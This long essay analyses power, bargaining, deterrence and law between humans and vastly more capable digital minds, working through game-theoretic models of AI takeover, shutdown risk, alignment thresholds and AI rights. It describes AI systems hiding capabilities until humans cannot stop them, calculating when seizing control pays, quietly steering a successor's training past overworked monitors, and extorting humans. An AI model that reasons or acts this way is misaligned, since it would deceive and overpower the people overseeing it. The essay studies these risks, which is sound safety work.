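Researchers have already gotten language models to underperform deliberately on tests. A digital mind might hide its ability while humans can still stop it, then reveal it once they no longer can, because a side that looks strong can demand a better deal. Steady growth would then look to humans like a sudden jump. Mohseni advises against deciding whether to halt based on capability alone, because that would reward hiding it.

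### The confrontation game

Mohseni looks at the choice mostly from the human side. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would do better to seize control than to keep cooperating. The AI earns 1 unit for every step of time it keeps running. At each step humans shut it down with probability s, and it values a unit in the next step at γ times a unit now, where γ is less than 1. Cooperation is then worth:

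1 / (1 − γ(1 − s))

If the AI takes over, it pays a one-time cost C and earns nothing in that step, but nobody can shut it down afterwards. That is worth:

γ / (1 − γ) − C

The AI gains by taking over if C is lower than the difference between γ / (1 − γ) and the value of cooperating. The table shows this limit for five cases, of which Saklakov works through the first, fourth and fifth:

| Value of the next step (γ) | Risk of shutdown per step (s) | Highest cost at which takeover pays |
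|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01% | never pays |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | never pays |

Patient systems have the most to gain from a takeover, because they care about all the future steps they would lose in a shutdown. Human suspicion matters just as much. If a takeover would reduce its payoff by 20, a patient AI will cooperate when the risk of shutdown is 0.1 percent per step and rebel when it is 1 percent. Humans who came to fear such a system and became more willing to shut it down could therefore give it a reason to rebel.

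Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. If the AI would gain by taking over, humans who foresee this will shut it down, and no stable peace exists. If the AI would lose by taking over, mutual trust is stable because neither side gains by abandoning it. Saklakov also rules out peace when the AI would neither gain nor lose by taking over, but under the usual definition of equilibrium, trust could still hold in that case because neither side would do better by changing its choice.

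In the game, the AI can only take everything or accept the current risk of shutdown, and humans can't offer it a better deal. The conclusion that conflict is unavoidable is therefore much stronger than bargaining theory supports.

Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead ended in shutdown, an AI in the first row, facing a cost of 1, would need about a 52 percent chance of success before trying. If its chance were 60 percent now but 95 percent in 20 steps, attacking at once would be worth about 58, while waiting would be worth about 79, even allowing for the risk of shutdown in the meantime. Continued upgrades would give such an AI more reason to wait, and humans might mistake its waiting for loyalty.

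### A digital mind that expects replacement

Waiting makes sense only for a digital mind that receives the upgrades itself. AI companies usually replace one model with another, and the new model may not share the old one's goals. An old model facing such a replacement is in the same position as the humans in the two-period example, because its power is about to fall.

Suppose the patient AI from the last example is certain to be switched off after the current step. Cooperating is now worth only 1, so a takeover attempt that subtracts 1 from its payoff would be worthwhile with just over a 2 percent chance of success. An AI in this position might act long before it was strong enough to be likely to win, which could give humans an early and fairly survivable warning.

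The system might also look for a deal. With a 10 percent chance of success, an attempt would be worth about 9 to it. A promise from humans to keep it running at a fifth of its usual rate would be worth about 20, so it would do better to accept if it believed them. Humans could gain a lot from such an offer while giving up little, particularly if the system also had to reveal what it could do.

A model that does AI research could also influence the goals of its successor. It would then have less need to fight, and humans would find this harder to notice than fighting. At Anthropic, according to IT之家, automated monitoring flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further checks, and people review about 50 of the most serious. Human reviewers could easily miss a subtle change to training data among so many records.

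### Would a cap on capability help?

Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems. In the two-period example, the humans would have no reason to attack now if a cap kept their later chance of winning above 15 percent. Slower growth would also give the two sides time to adjust their agreements as power shifted.

The idea has some support within the industry. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control, and The Decoder reports that the company wants the world to have the option of a verifiable pause. According to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026), a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urged the US government to help countries work together to control the pace of automated AI development.

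Deciding what to cap is difficult because a limit on each model's ability would not limit the number of copies. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) describes DeepMind researchers' argument that superintelligence could emerge even if every model stayed at human level. A thousand copies multiplying tenfold each year would become 100 million in five years, and together they might outperform any human organisation.

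A limit on hardware would curb the growth in copies, but it wouldn't stop software from improving. If the cost of a given level of AI performance kept falling thirteenfold a year, as Epoch AI found, the same chips could do 13 times as much work after one year. Progress would probably slow once researchers had fewer new chips for experiments, though nobody knows by how much.

Capping models while letting hardware grow would be worse in one respect, because a developer who broke the cap could create the sudden jump that it was supposed to prevent. The world's raw computing power recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a developer who did so after three years would have access to about 18 times as much hardware as when the cap began.

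Humans would also have to check that everyone was complying. An analyst in The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* argues that computing resources and research on algorithms are much harder to track than nuclear facilities. This is truer of algorithms, because inspectors can find the largest data centres from satellite images, but a team of researchers or digital minds could discover a better training method without building anything. Capability tests might not reveal the discovery either, since a system that expected crossing the limit to trigger a halt would have the reason Mohseni describes to hide its ability.

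A useful cap on upgrades would have to cover hardware as well as models, and restrict how much AI research AI systems do without close human supervision. It would also have to apply to all the leading developers, because capping only some would shift power to the others. Humans would lose some of the benefits of faster progress, including medical ones, so they might be reluctant to keep the cap for long. They would be best able to enforce it before digital minds became strong enough to resist, but the danger would also be easiest to doubt then.

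## What could keep a far stronger side from taking what humans have?

If nobody limits their growth, digital minds may one day be able to take whatever humans have. They might still hold back because they need human work, fear the damage humans could do, or care what happens to people. As they became more capable, they would probably need and fear humans less, so a great deal could depend on how much they cared.

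### A stable relationship can be a bad one

Strategic stability means that neither side gains by striking first or racing for more power. The idea dates from the early Cold War. In 1951 the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union had 25, but American officials still feared a surprise attack, according to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). In the foreword to that collection, Schelling explains that strategists borrowed the term from physics, where a stable equilibrium recovers after a disturbance. They have never agreed on an exact definition.

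Schelling also asks whether strategic stability is always good. It might not be between humans and far stronger digital minds. A farmer and a herd of cattle have a very stable relationship, because the cattle would gain nothing by attacking and the farmer has no need to. Humans who had lost all their power could have a similarly stable relationship with digital minds.

Mohseni therefore uses a more demanding standard, mutualism, the biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. Humans must be better off than they were before AI, and the AI must be better off than it would be without humans. A settlement can easily fail this test. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for "protection" prefers paying to having the shop burned down, but would be better off if the gang had never come. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, what it would get if bargaining failed.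 For humans, that could be much worse than life before AI.

### Mohseni's model

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The outcome depends on these quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Human productivity (s) | How much humans can do with resources: 1 before AI, more with its help |
| Capability (κ) | The AI's output toward its own goal per unit of resources |
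| Independence (θ) | The fraction of its output that the AI could produce without humans |
| Support threshold | The smallest share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going |
| Humans' cost of conflict (δ) | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that humans lose if bargaining fails |
| AI's cost of conflict (γ) | The output the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
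| AI's bargaining power (w) | Its advantage in patience, speed and making commitments, from 0 to 1 |
| Alignment (α) | The weight the AI gives to the human payoff, from 0 to 1 |

For calculations, Mohseni uses this formula:

human payoff = 1 − e^(−s × x)

Each extra unit of resources helps humans less than the one before. Before AI, humans have all the resources and s, the productivity of those resources, is 1, so their payoff is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. With AI's help, they can reach the same payoff with a share of 1/s. If AI makes humans' resources five times as productive, humans need a share of 0.2 to be as well off as before.

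The AI produces κ × (1 − x) if humans get at least the support threshold. If they get less, human work stops and the AI produces only a fraction θ of that amount. If bargaining fails, humans get (1 − δ) × 0.63. An AI with no alignment gets what it could produce alone with all the resources, κ × θ, minus any damage from the conflict. The two sides settle on the share that gives the highest value of:

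(humans' gain over their disagreement point)^(1 − w) × (AI's gain over its disagreement point)^w

The mathematician John Nash proposed the version of this model with equal bargaining power in 1950. The model applies even if the two sides never hold talks, as long as each can affect the other and what they would get without cooperation influences how they divide the resources.

### What humans could get by trade

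Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans and humans cannot damage it. Its capability is 10 and its independence is 0.5, so it can produce 5 units alone. If it leaves humans a share x and they keep working, it produces 10 × (1 − x), which is more than 5 when x is below 0.5. Any share between 0.2 and 0.5 therefore makes both sides better off.

If independence rises to 0.9, the AI can produce 9 units alone and will give up at most a share of 0.1, half of what humans need. In general, it will give up at most 1 − θ. Exchange can therefore sustain humans only while independence is below 0.8, assuming the support threshold is no larger than 0.2. Raising capability from 10 to 100 makes no difference by itself, because it multiplies the AI's output with and without humans by the same factor.

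Mohseni assumes that independence will grow with capability. It would come close to 1 if AI could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. This is plausible but not certain, since new tasks for humans might keep appearing. Humans could also come to need a smaller share of resources. If AI made resources 100 times as productive in human hands, a share of 0.01 would be enough to match life before AI. Trade could provide that share until independence reached 0.99, as long as humans needed no more than that to do their work.

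Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. The table shows the settlement when independence is 0.5, the support threshold is 0.05, and humans would lose half their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed:

| AI's bargaining power | Human share | Human payoff (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| almost 1 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

In the last row, the AI still depends on humans for half its output, but humans are only half as well off as before. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions and found that a deal benefiting both sides was possible in 62 percent of them. Without alignment, the deal the two sides reached benefited both in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

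Competition between AI systems for human partners would help, but it could get humans a share of at most 1 − θ, where θ is the AI systems' independence from humans. If θ is 0.95, humans could get no more than 0.05, however fierce the competition. AI systems that are copies of one model might not compete at all.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have a well-known reason to expect trade to last even if AI becomes better than humans at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 1,000 reports or repair 100 machines in an hour, while a human can write one report or repair one machine. The AI gives up 10 reports for every machine it repairs, but the human gives up only one. If the AI gives the human five reports for each repair, both are better off. The human has a comparative advantage in repairs despite being far worse at them.

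Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies this to radiologists. The computing power an AI would need for a task requiring judgement might be enough to diagnose thousands of other scans, so it could make sense to leave the judgement to a person. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni discusses, similarly argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs because the total amount of AI is limited.

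The theory is less useful when one side can take what the other owns. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theory assumes each side could choose to be left alone. It shows that trading is at least as good as no contact, but not that it is better than killing the other side and taking its property. In the example, the AI gains five reports an hour from hiring the human. If the land that feeds the human could instead power computers that write 20 reports an hour, the AI would gain more by taking the land. Smith accepts a similar exception, where people can turn energy into more computing and starving humans to do so becomes profitable.

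Trade and dispossession can also happen together. European colonists traded extensively with Native Americans, above all for furs, but settlers still took most Native land.

The theory of comparative advantage also does not determine how the gains from trade are divided. Econlib notes that very cheap computing could lower the floor under human wages. In Mohseni's model, comparative advantage means only that independence is below 1. For humans to be as well off as before AI, the value of what they contribute must also exceed the value of the resources they need.

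### Why people don't trade with ants

People who expect digital minds to ignore human offers often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks ants could do useful work, but people don't hire them because they have no way to explain the job or promise payment. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, so Grace guesses that it might work for $5 worth of sugar. In return, it could perhaps clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner in the United States costs around $35 an hour. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes or look for leaks behind walls.

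Unlike humans dealing with ants, digital minds could explain what they wanted. Even people with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, and digital minds might find it worth paying them to do so if removing them by force were expensive.

Grace admits that the comparison could eventually stop favoring humans. Ants can do things that people cannot, whereas AI might learn to do everything that humans can. Payments to humans for moving out of the way would also shrink as force took fewer resources, because a digital mind that could clear a valley of people using almost none would have little reason to buy the land from them.

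### Mitochondria and draught horses

Some very unequal partners in biology have stayed together for a long time. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria and have lasted for more than a billion years inside far larger hosts. But most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus, so the host controls them. Mohseni also mentions a single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, that acquired another way to do an essential job of its mitochondrion and then lost the mitochondrion altogether.

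Draught horses were in a similar position. In 1863, Butler expected machines to look after people much as people looked after horses. But he was writing before tractors and motor vehicles, and once those arrived, the United States lost most of its horses and mules.

Weaker partners in nature often protect themselves by withholding something. Soybean plants reduce the oxygen supply to root bacteria that stop providing nitrogen, so bacteria that keep providing it do better. Horses had no such power over the farmers who replaced them with tractors. Humans have more power than horses did because they can organise, own property and damage machines, so they would not necessarily share the horses' fate as soon as digital minds stopped needing their work. People still keep horses for sport and company, but they choose how many to breed, and humans kept as pets by digital minds would have equally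 little control over their future.

### How much would digital minds have to care?

Suppose that the AI has become fully independent and humans cannot hurt it. It will then leave them a share of 0.2 only if it cares enough about their welfare. When capability is 10, that share costs the AI 2 units of its own output and gives humans a payoff of 0.63. The AI prefers this to keeping everything only if:

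α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × 2

Alignment must therefore be at least 0.76. At a capability of 100, the same share means giving up 20 units, and the required alignment rises to 0.97. These minimums hold however the two sides bargain. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power needs to care more, because it will keep giving only while it values the next small increase in the human payoff more than the output it loses.

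| Capability | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The exact figures depend on the units of the two payoffs, but under any fixed choice of units the requirement keeps rising toward 1.

An AI may also learn to care about the wrong thing. If training rewards it for making people report that they are satisfied, it may care about the reports more than the people. Mohseni shows that if an AI has an alignment of 0.97 toward a measure that only half reflects human welfare, it bargains like one with an alignment of 0.94. At a capability of 100, that would leave humans worse off than before AI.

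### Are the goals of digital minds insatiable?

The requirement approaches perfect alignment only if the AI's goals are insatiable. Mohseni calls goals insatiable if, as capability grows, an extra unit of resources becomes worth ever more to the AI compared with what it is worth to humans. Many goals could be insatiable, since an AI that wants to prove theorems or build spacecraft can always use more energy. But some goals might have a limit. If an AI could achieve everything it wanted with 70 percent of all resources, it would lose nothing by leaving humans 20 percent, and the slightest concern for them would be enough for it to do so.

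Mohseni's results depend heavily on whether the value of the AI's goal is assumed to grow with its capability. When independence, the AI's bargaining power and humans' losses from conflict are all high, the median alignment required is 0.98 if the value grows and 0.51 if it doesn't. Across all cases, 42 percent require an alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999 if the value grows, and none do if it doesn't.

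Economic growth could also keep the minimum alignment from rising. If capability rose from 10 to 100 and human productivity also rose tenfold, humans would need a share of only 0.02, and the minimum would stay at 0.76. Mohseni answers that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce the amounts only so far. This is true, but those amounts may be a tiny fraction of the total if digital minds can draw on energy and materials from space. An insatiable AI would still have a reason to take that fraction.

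Nobody knows whether training will produce insatiable goals in very capable systems. If it produced many systems with modest goals and a few with insatiable ones, those few might eventually control most resources because they would never stop collecting them.

Even an AI with limited goals might leave humans worse off if humans value being able to correct it. Mohseni considers an AI with nearly all the bargaining power and humans who would not accept any amount of wealth for losing all control. Suppose that control makes up a fifth of what humans value, and that under full human control, an AI that has achieved 80 percent of its goal has a 50 percent chance of being corrected. The AI will accept that control only if its alignment is at least 0.67. If the chance of correction were 10 percent, 0.29 would be enough. An AI therefore has to care more about humans to accept more effective oversight.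 The result would be less worrying if people were willing to trade some control for a much better life, as they often are.

### Less need, less reason to harm

Independence may also benefit humans. In a comment on the post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that as humans lose influence, they become easier to harm but also less worth harming. Most people today have no reason to fight hunter-gatherers, but they would have one if hunter-gatherers ran the world's governments and made decisions that others strongly opposed.

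Barnett accepts that people harm wild animals without meaning to, by clearing forests and building roads, but expects digital minds to treat humans better. Unlike animals, humans can negotiate and make agreements, and they might upgrade themselves or become emulations. AI systems might also develop norms that protect less capable agents, because each system could expect newer ones to overtake it, much as people protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old themselves.

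Barnett is probably right that digital minds would have no need to attack people who were not in their way. But farmers and ranchers took most of the land hunter-gatherers once lived on, often without regarding them as a political threat. Mohseni agrees that an AI could leave humans as well off as before if it wanted nothing they had. An AI that wanted more land or energy, however, could harm them without a war by outbidding them for it.

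The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to Barnett, warns that a bargain between unequal sides can amount to extortion. An AI that could start a pandemic might offer not to in return for money. Both sides would prefer this deal to a pandemic, but the same AI or another could come back five minutes later with a larger demand. The terms would get worse for humans as they became less able to fight back.

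Byrnes also doubts that norms would protect humans. Most people want the approval of others they respect, so they follow norms even when nobody is watching, and they punish the small minority who don't. A population of AI systems without that motive would need constant enforcement, and the enforcers might be just as selfish. Newer systems would also gain nothing by keeping their predecessors' promise to protect outdated systems.

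Barnett replies that people mostly learned to respect property and contracts because these arrangements worked, and that AI systems could do the same. Barnett also thinks an economy with AI would be so productive that humans could retire comfortably even under extortion, but admits to not having fully defended this view. A defence would have to explain why an AI would leave humans anything once they added nothing to its output and could not hurt it, which seems hard to do unless the AI is at least partly aligned.

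### Selection among AI systems

A population of digital minds would include many variants, and those that leave resources to humans could be at a disadvantage. If each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps, an aligned variant that leaves humans 20% of its resources will grow more slowly than a misaligned one that keeps everything. Unless something limits the misaligned variant's growth, it will come to dominate the population.

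Mohseni shows that aligned variants survive only if:

chance of detection × fraction of resources taken away ≥ share left to humans

If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take away 30 percent of their resources, the average penalty is 0.15, which is too small to make misaligned variants die out. If monitors take away half of those resources instead, the average penalty is 0.25, and the misaligned variants die out.

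The danger is greater if the monitors come from the same population, because each time a misaligned system replaces an aligned one, a monitor is lost too. With an initial penalty of 0.25, misaligned variants die out if they start below 20 percent of the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population they watch. Human monitors would meet this condition, but they could check only a small part of what digital minds did.

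One very kind AI could not make up for others that care less. If several AI systems care about humans, each would prefer that another support them, and the kindest end up giving the most. They then grow more slowly than the rest and have less and less to give. In one of Mohseni's simulations, the AI population becomes steadily more capable and independent. If its mix of variants stays fixed, the average human becomes worse off than before AI about three quarters of the way to full independence. If selection among the variants is fast, this happens less than a third of the way there.

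The growth assumption doesn't describe present AI systems well. Developers decide which models to copy, largely based on what customers will pay for, so the process resembles dog breeding more than natural selection. Customers would soon stop using a model that kept their resources for itself. The result would be more relevant if AI systems owned their hardware and could pay for their own copies.

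### Who holds the chokepoint?

Humans are also divided into many parties. If digital minds can buy the same service from several groups of people, those groups will undercut one another until each gets no more than its disagreement point. Mohseni proves that this happens no matter how badly the AI needs the service. A single company that made an essential machine could therefore have much more leverage than a million interchangeable electricians, who might have almost none. The electricians could gain leverage only by acting together, for example through a union that nobody could bypass.

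Controlling AI through its supply of chips and data centres would give leverage to whoever controlled that supply. In one calculation, the 5 percent of people who control what the AI depends on stay better off than before AI until its independence reaches about 0.92, even if it has no alignment at all. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when its independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when its independence is 0.9.

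These figures assume that ordinary people have less bargaining power than the small group and would lose more in a conflict. When Mohseni gave ordinary people the same bargaining power and the same losses from conflict as the small group, they needed no alignment at an independence of 0.5, so the gap at that level comes from these assumptions. People who are easy to replace do tend to have less bargaining power, though. If the calculation is roughly right, most humans could lose out while the species as a whole still had leverage, and their future would depend on how much the controlling group cared about them.

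### What a credible human threat would require

Humans who had nothing left to sell might still be able to protect themselves by deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by threatening to cause harm in return. In Mohseni's model, this leverage adds to whatever humans have through the AI's need for them. They can stay as well off as before AI, without alignment, only if:

share humans need < (1 − θ) + γ

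When independence is 0.9 and humans could destroy 15 percent of the AI's maximum output, the right side is 0.25, which is enough to protect a share of 0.2. At full independence, humans would have to be able to destroy more than 20 percent of that output to protect the same share.

The digital minds must also believe that humans would carry out the threat. They would lose by seizing the humans' share if:

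chance of retaliation × output destroyed > output gained by taking the share

Suppose humans hold a 20 percent share of output and can destroy 5 units of it. At a capability of 10, the AI would gain 2 units by seizing that share, so a 40 percent chance of retaliation is just enough to cancel the gain. At a capability of 100, it would gain 20 units, and even certain retaliation would not deter it. To keep deterring the AI, human weapons would have to improve about as fast as it did. Emulations crowded into a few dense cities would be easier to threaten, at least at first.

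Humans' means of retaliation would have to survive a surprise attack. Schelling, in Colby and Gerson's collection, recalls that American strategists took 12 years to recognise this about their nuclear forces. The United States then kept some bombers in the air at all times and put missiles in dispersed, hardened silos and on submarines. Humans would need switches and weapons that did not depend on computers the digital minds could break into, and people who could use them after communications had failed.

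A threat can also be too terrible to believe. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes this problem in the 1961 crisis over West Berlin, which Soviet-bloc forces surrounded. The United States could threaten all-out nuclear war, but Schelling doubted that this would deter an attack on the city. He advised President Kennedy to plan for using a few nuclear weapons to show resolve. The defence official Paul Nitze objected that if the Americans used three, the Soviets might use six, then the Americans twelve, until one side tried to win with a massive first strike. Humans who threatened to destroy the power grids that kept them alive would also struggle to be believed. Smaller threats, such as cutting power to one data centre at a time, would be easier to believe but might also lead to escalation.

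Deterrence works better if neither side fears a sudden attack. Robert McNamara told US senators he was glad the Soviets were building missiles that could survive an American strike, because they would then have less reason to attack first. A digital mind with safe backups would have less reason to attack humans before they could switch it off. But the backups would also reduce the damage humans could threaten, so a more stable relationship could leave humans in a weaker position.

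A human threat of massive damage might also fail to prevent small losses. Some Cold War analysts worried that "too much stability" would let the Soviet Union attack Western Europe without fear of an American nuclear response. Digital minds could likewise take one mine or river valley at a time, never enough to make humans risk everything they had left. It would also be dangerous for humans to use threats to gain more, since digital minds would then have a stronger reason to destroy humans' ability to make threats.

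### Brain emulations and computer security

For emulations, computer security might matter more than the number of weapons. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in computing power. If computing power were easy to steal, emulations would be more likely to upset the balance of power in the world. An emulation needs processing time as a person needs food and shelter. An attacker that stole it could run more copies of its own soldiers while stopping the enemy's, so striking first would be very tempting.

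Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively think that computers can be made secure and that, if so, open research on emulation would be safer than secret research. If computers stay deeply insecure, openness might be more dangerous. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is a bad sign for the security of current software, but it doesn't show that secure systems are impossible. But secure computers would also protect hostile emulations from human sabotage.

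They also suggest that emulation would be safer if it came early, because slow processors would make its effects more gradual. The world has built a great deal of computing power since 2014, so some of that advantage is probably gone.

### Mutual sabotage between states

The best-known proposal for AI deterrence concerns rival countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and others, calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a rival built a vastly more powerful AI, a state would be in danger whether or not the rival kept control of it. States would therefore disable threatening projects before they succeeded. Each state would have less reason to race ahead because it would expect this response.

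*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this kind of deterrence as promising, but more likely to slow both sides down than to stop AI progress permanently. It also risks military escalation, and it could become very unstable if AI projects became able to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage. States could then threaten only missile strikes, and they might have to decide quickly whether to launch them.

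Even if the proposal worked, it would show little about whether humans could deter digital minds. Both sides are states, with cities and citizens to lose and roughly similar ways of hurting each other. Each threatens to sabotage an AI project that its rival is still building, so the AI is the target of the threat and has no part in the bargain. If digital minds had already spread to many countries, humans would have no single project to sabotage. If those minds could also supply themselves, humans would have to threaten a large part of their total output.

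Sabotage between states might still help humans by delaying the loss of their leverage. A delay of several years would give them time to study how AI systems acquire goals and to keep some essential supplies under human control. But sabotage could give a capable system another reason to conceal its progress, since foreign governments would be looking for projects to destroy.

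## Could law and rights protect the weaker side?

A frail person can own a house without being able to defend it, because the police and courts protect it. If law worked the same way between humans and digital minds, people might keep what they had even if digital minds did not need, fear or love them. Some philosophers have doubted that law could work this way, since human law developed among people of roughly equal strength.

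### Does justice need rough equality?

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people accept government because nobody is safe without it. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining forces with others, so everyone has a reason to stop fighting if the rest do. Hobbes also imagined a man with irresistible power, and saw no reason why such a man should not rule everyone else as he pleased.

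David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind to resist them. He thought people should treat these creatures gently but would not owe them justice. The creatures could own nothing, because they would have to give up whatever humans wanted. Humans would be the weak creatures among far more capable digital minds. Hume added that Europeans had been tempted to see Native Americans this way and had abandoned all restraints of justice towards them. A side may therefore stop obeying the law merely because it believes the other is helpless.

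The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that nobody can dominate everyone else for long without help, because even the strongest must sleep. This approximate equality gives people a reason to accept rules that restrain them all. Hart also thought that rules against violence might lose their point if people had shells like giant land crabs. Digital minds don't sleep, and saved copies would protect them somewhat as a shell would. But they would still need electricity, so at first humans might not be as helpless as Hume's creatures.

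In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that treating justice as a bargain among near equals fails people with severe disabilities, people in poor countries and animals, because others may gain little by cooperating with them. In her view, their dignity gives them a claim to a decent life, whatever they can offer or threaten. Many societies support citizens who could never repay them, so the strong can act on such a principle. But these societies do so because enough people care, and digital minds that accepted Nussbaum's argument would already be partly aligned.

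Shulman and Bostrom warn that dividing resources by bargaining power comes "perilously close" to saying that might makes right. That rule would entitle humans to a large share while they were stronger, but to very little after the balance shifted.

### Hanson's retirees

Robin Hanson thinks humans could rely on digital minds' own need for law. Digital minds would presumably still disagree with each other, and they would need some way to own things, lend money and settle disputes. Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) concludes that a shared law to keep the peace matters more in the long run than shared values. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property. If the robots used the same law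 with humans as among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their savings in a very rich world.

Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* suggests that people fear robots because their distant ancestors had good reason to fear strangers. Humans have since learned to live with people unlike themselves through trade, contracts, law and treaties. The other side need only be similar enough to use these methods.

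A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* asked why engineers who could make robots value the law would not give them other good values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* adds that an AI that wanted what was good for humans would be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. Both points are fair, but law might still work if training failed, because an AI that obeys to avoid punishment by others doesn't need good values.

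The comparison with retirement leaves out some things that protect real retirees. They can vote, and many have younger relatives who would object if somebody robbed them. Retirees also need savings, and many people own almost nothing.

### Law for some and not for others

Groups have often kept good law among themselves while dispossessing outsiders. Hart noted that a society must offer mutual restraint to some of its members to survive, but need not offer it to all. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The federal government did not protect the Cherokee, and in 1838 its soldiers drove them west. Thousands died, and property law continued to serve the settlers who took Cherokee farms.

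Robbing one group can damage trade for others. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants could not recover a loan once the borrower was in prison, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. Digital minds might face similar losses if they robbed humans, especially if both owned shares in the same companies. But exact records of who owned each share would make it easier to rob only the humans.

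Hanson sees farmers as a more hopeful precedent, since they did not exterminate all foragers and industrial societies have not exterminated traditional farmers. Critics reply that foragers survived mainly in places that farmers could not easily reach or did not want. Ancient DNA shows that farmers who spread across Europe from what is now Turkey had children with local foragers, and in many places the foragers' share of ancestry later rose. But in Britain, farmers replaced almost the whole earlier population, though DNA alone can't show how much killing this involved. The survival of some foragers is therefore weak evidence that farmers' law protected them, and it gives humans little reason to expect protection if they live on land that digital minds want.

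### From one fight to many trades

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein propose to protect humans by giving AI systems rights. Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose system shares 40 percent of its goals would prefer one that shares 80 percent, so the company has a reason to switch off or retrain its current system. That system has a reason to resist, and because governments would help the company, the system also has a reason to disable humans in general. Threats of punishment would not deter it, because it expects to be switched off or retrained anyway.

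Salib and Goldstein represent this situation with a game. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans':

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Totschnig describes, so both sides attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000. The numbers are invented, but their order reflects the assumptions that striking first is a large advantage and that a successful attack permanently disables the other side.

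Humans could try giving AI systems a right not to be deleted. The game would then change, because humans could no longer destroy an AI at will but could still make it work mostly for them:

| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

When humans exploit the AI, it now gets more by obeying than by attacking, and humans get more by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. This keeps the peace, but if humans stopped exploiting the AI, it would gain by attacking them.

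The arrangement is also fragile. Suppose an unanswered attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans and an obedient AI would have 3,999 to share. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone, so no division would satisfy both. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that an AI would trust humans to keep honouring a right that required them to give up so much.

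A contract not to attack wouldn't solve the problem, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other cheated. The AI would also need the right to own property, so that nobody could confiscate its pay, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it. Their payoffs for one trade show why enforcement matters:

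| What the two sides do | Without an enforceable contract | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the bargain | 3 each | 3 each |
| One side cheats | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Neither performs | 1 each | 1 each |

Without a contract, each side gains by cheating. With one, each does best by keeping the bargain. A gain of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 from an unanswered attack, but the sides can trade repeatedly and can fight only once. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001:

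| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI keeps trading** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

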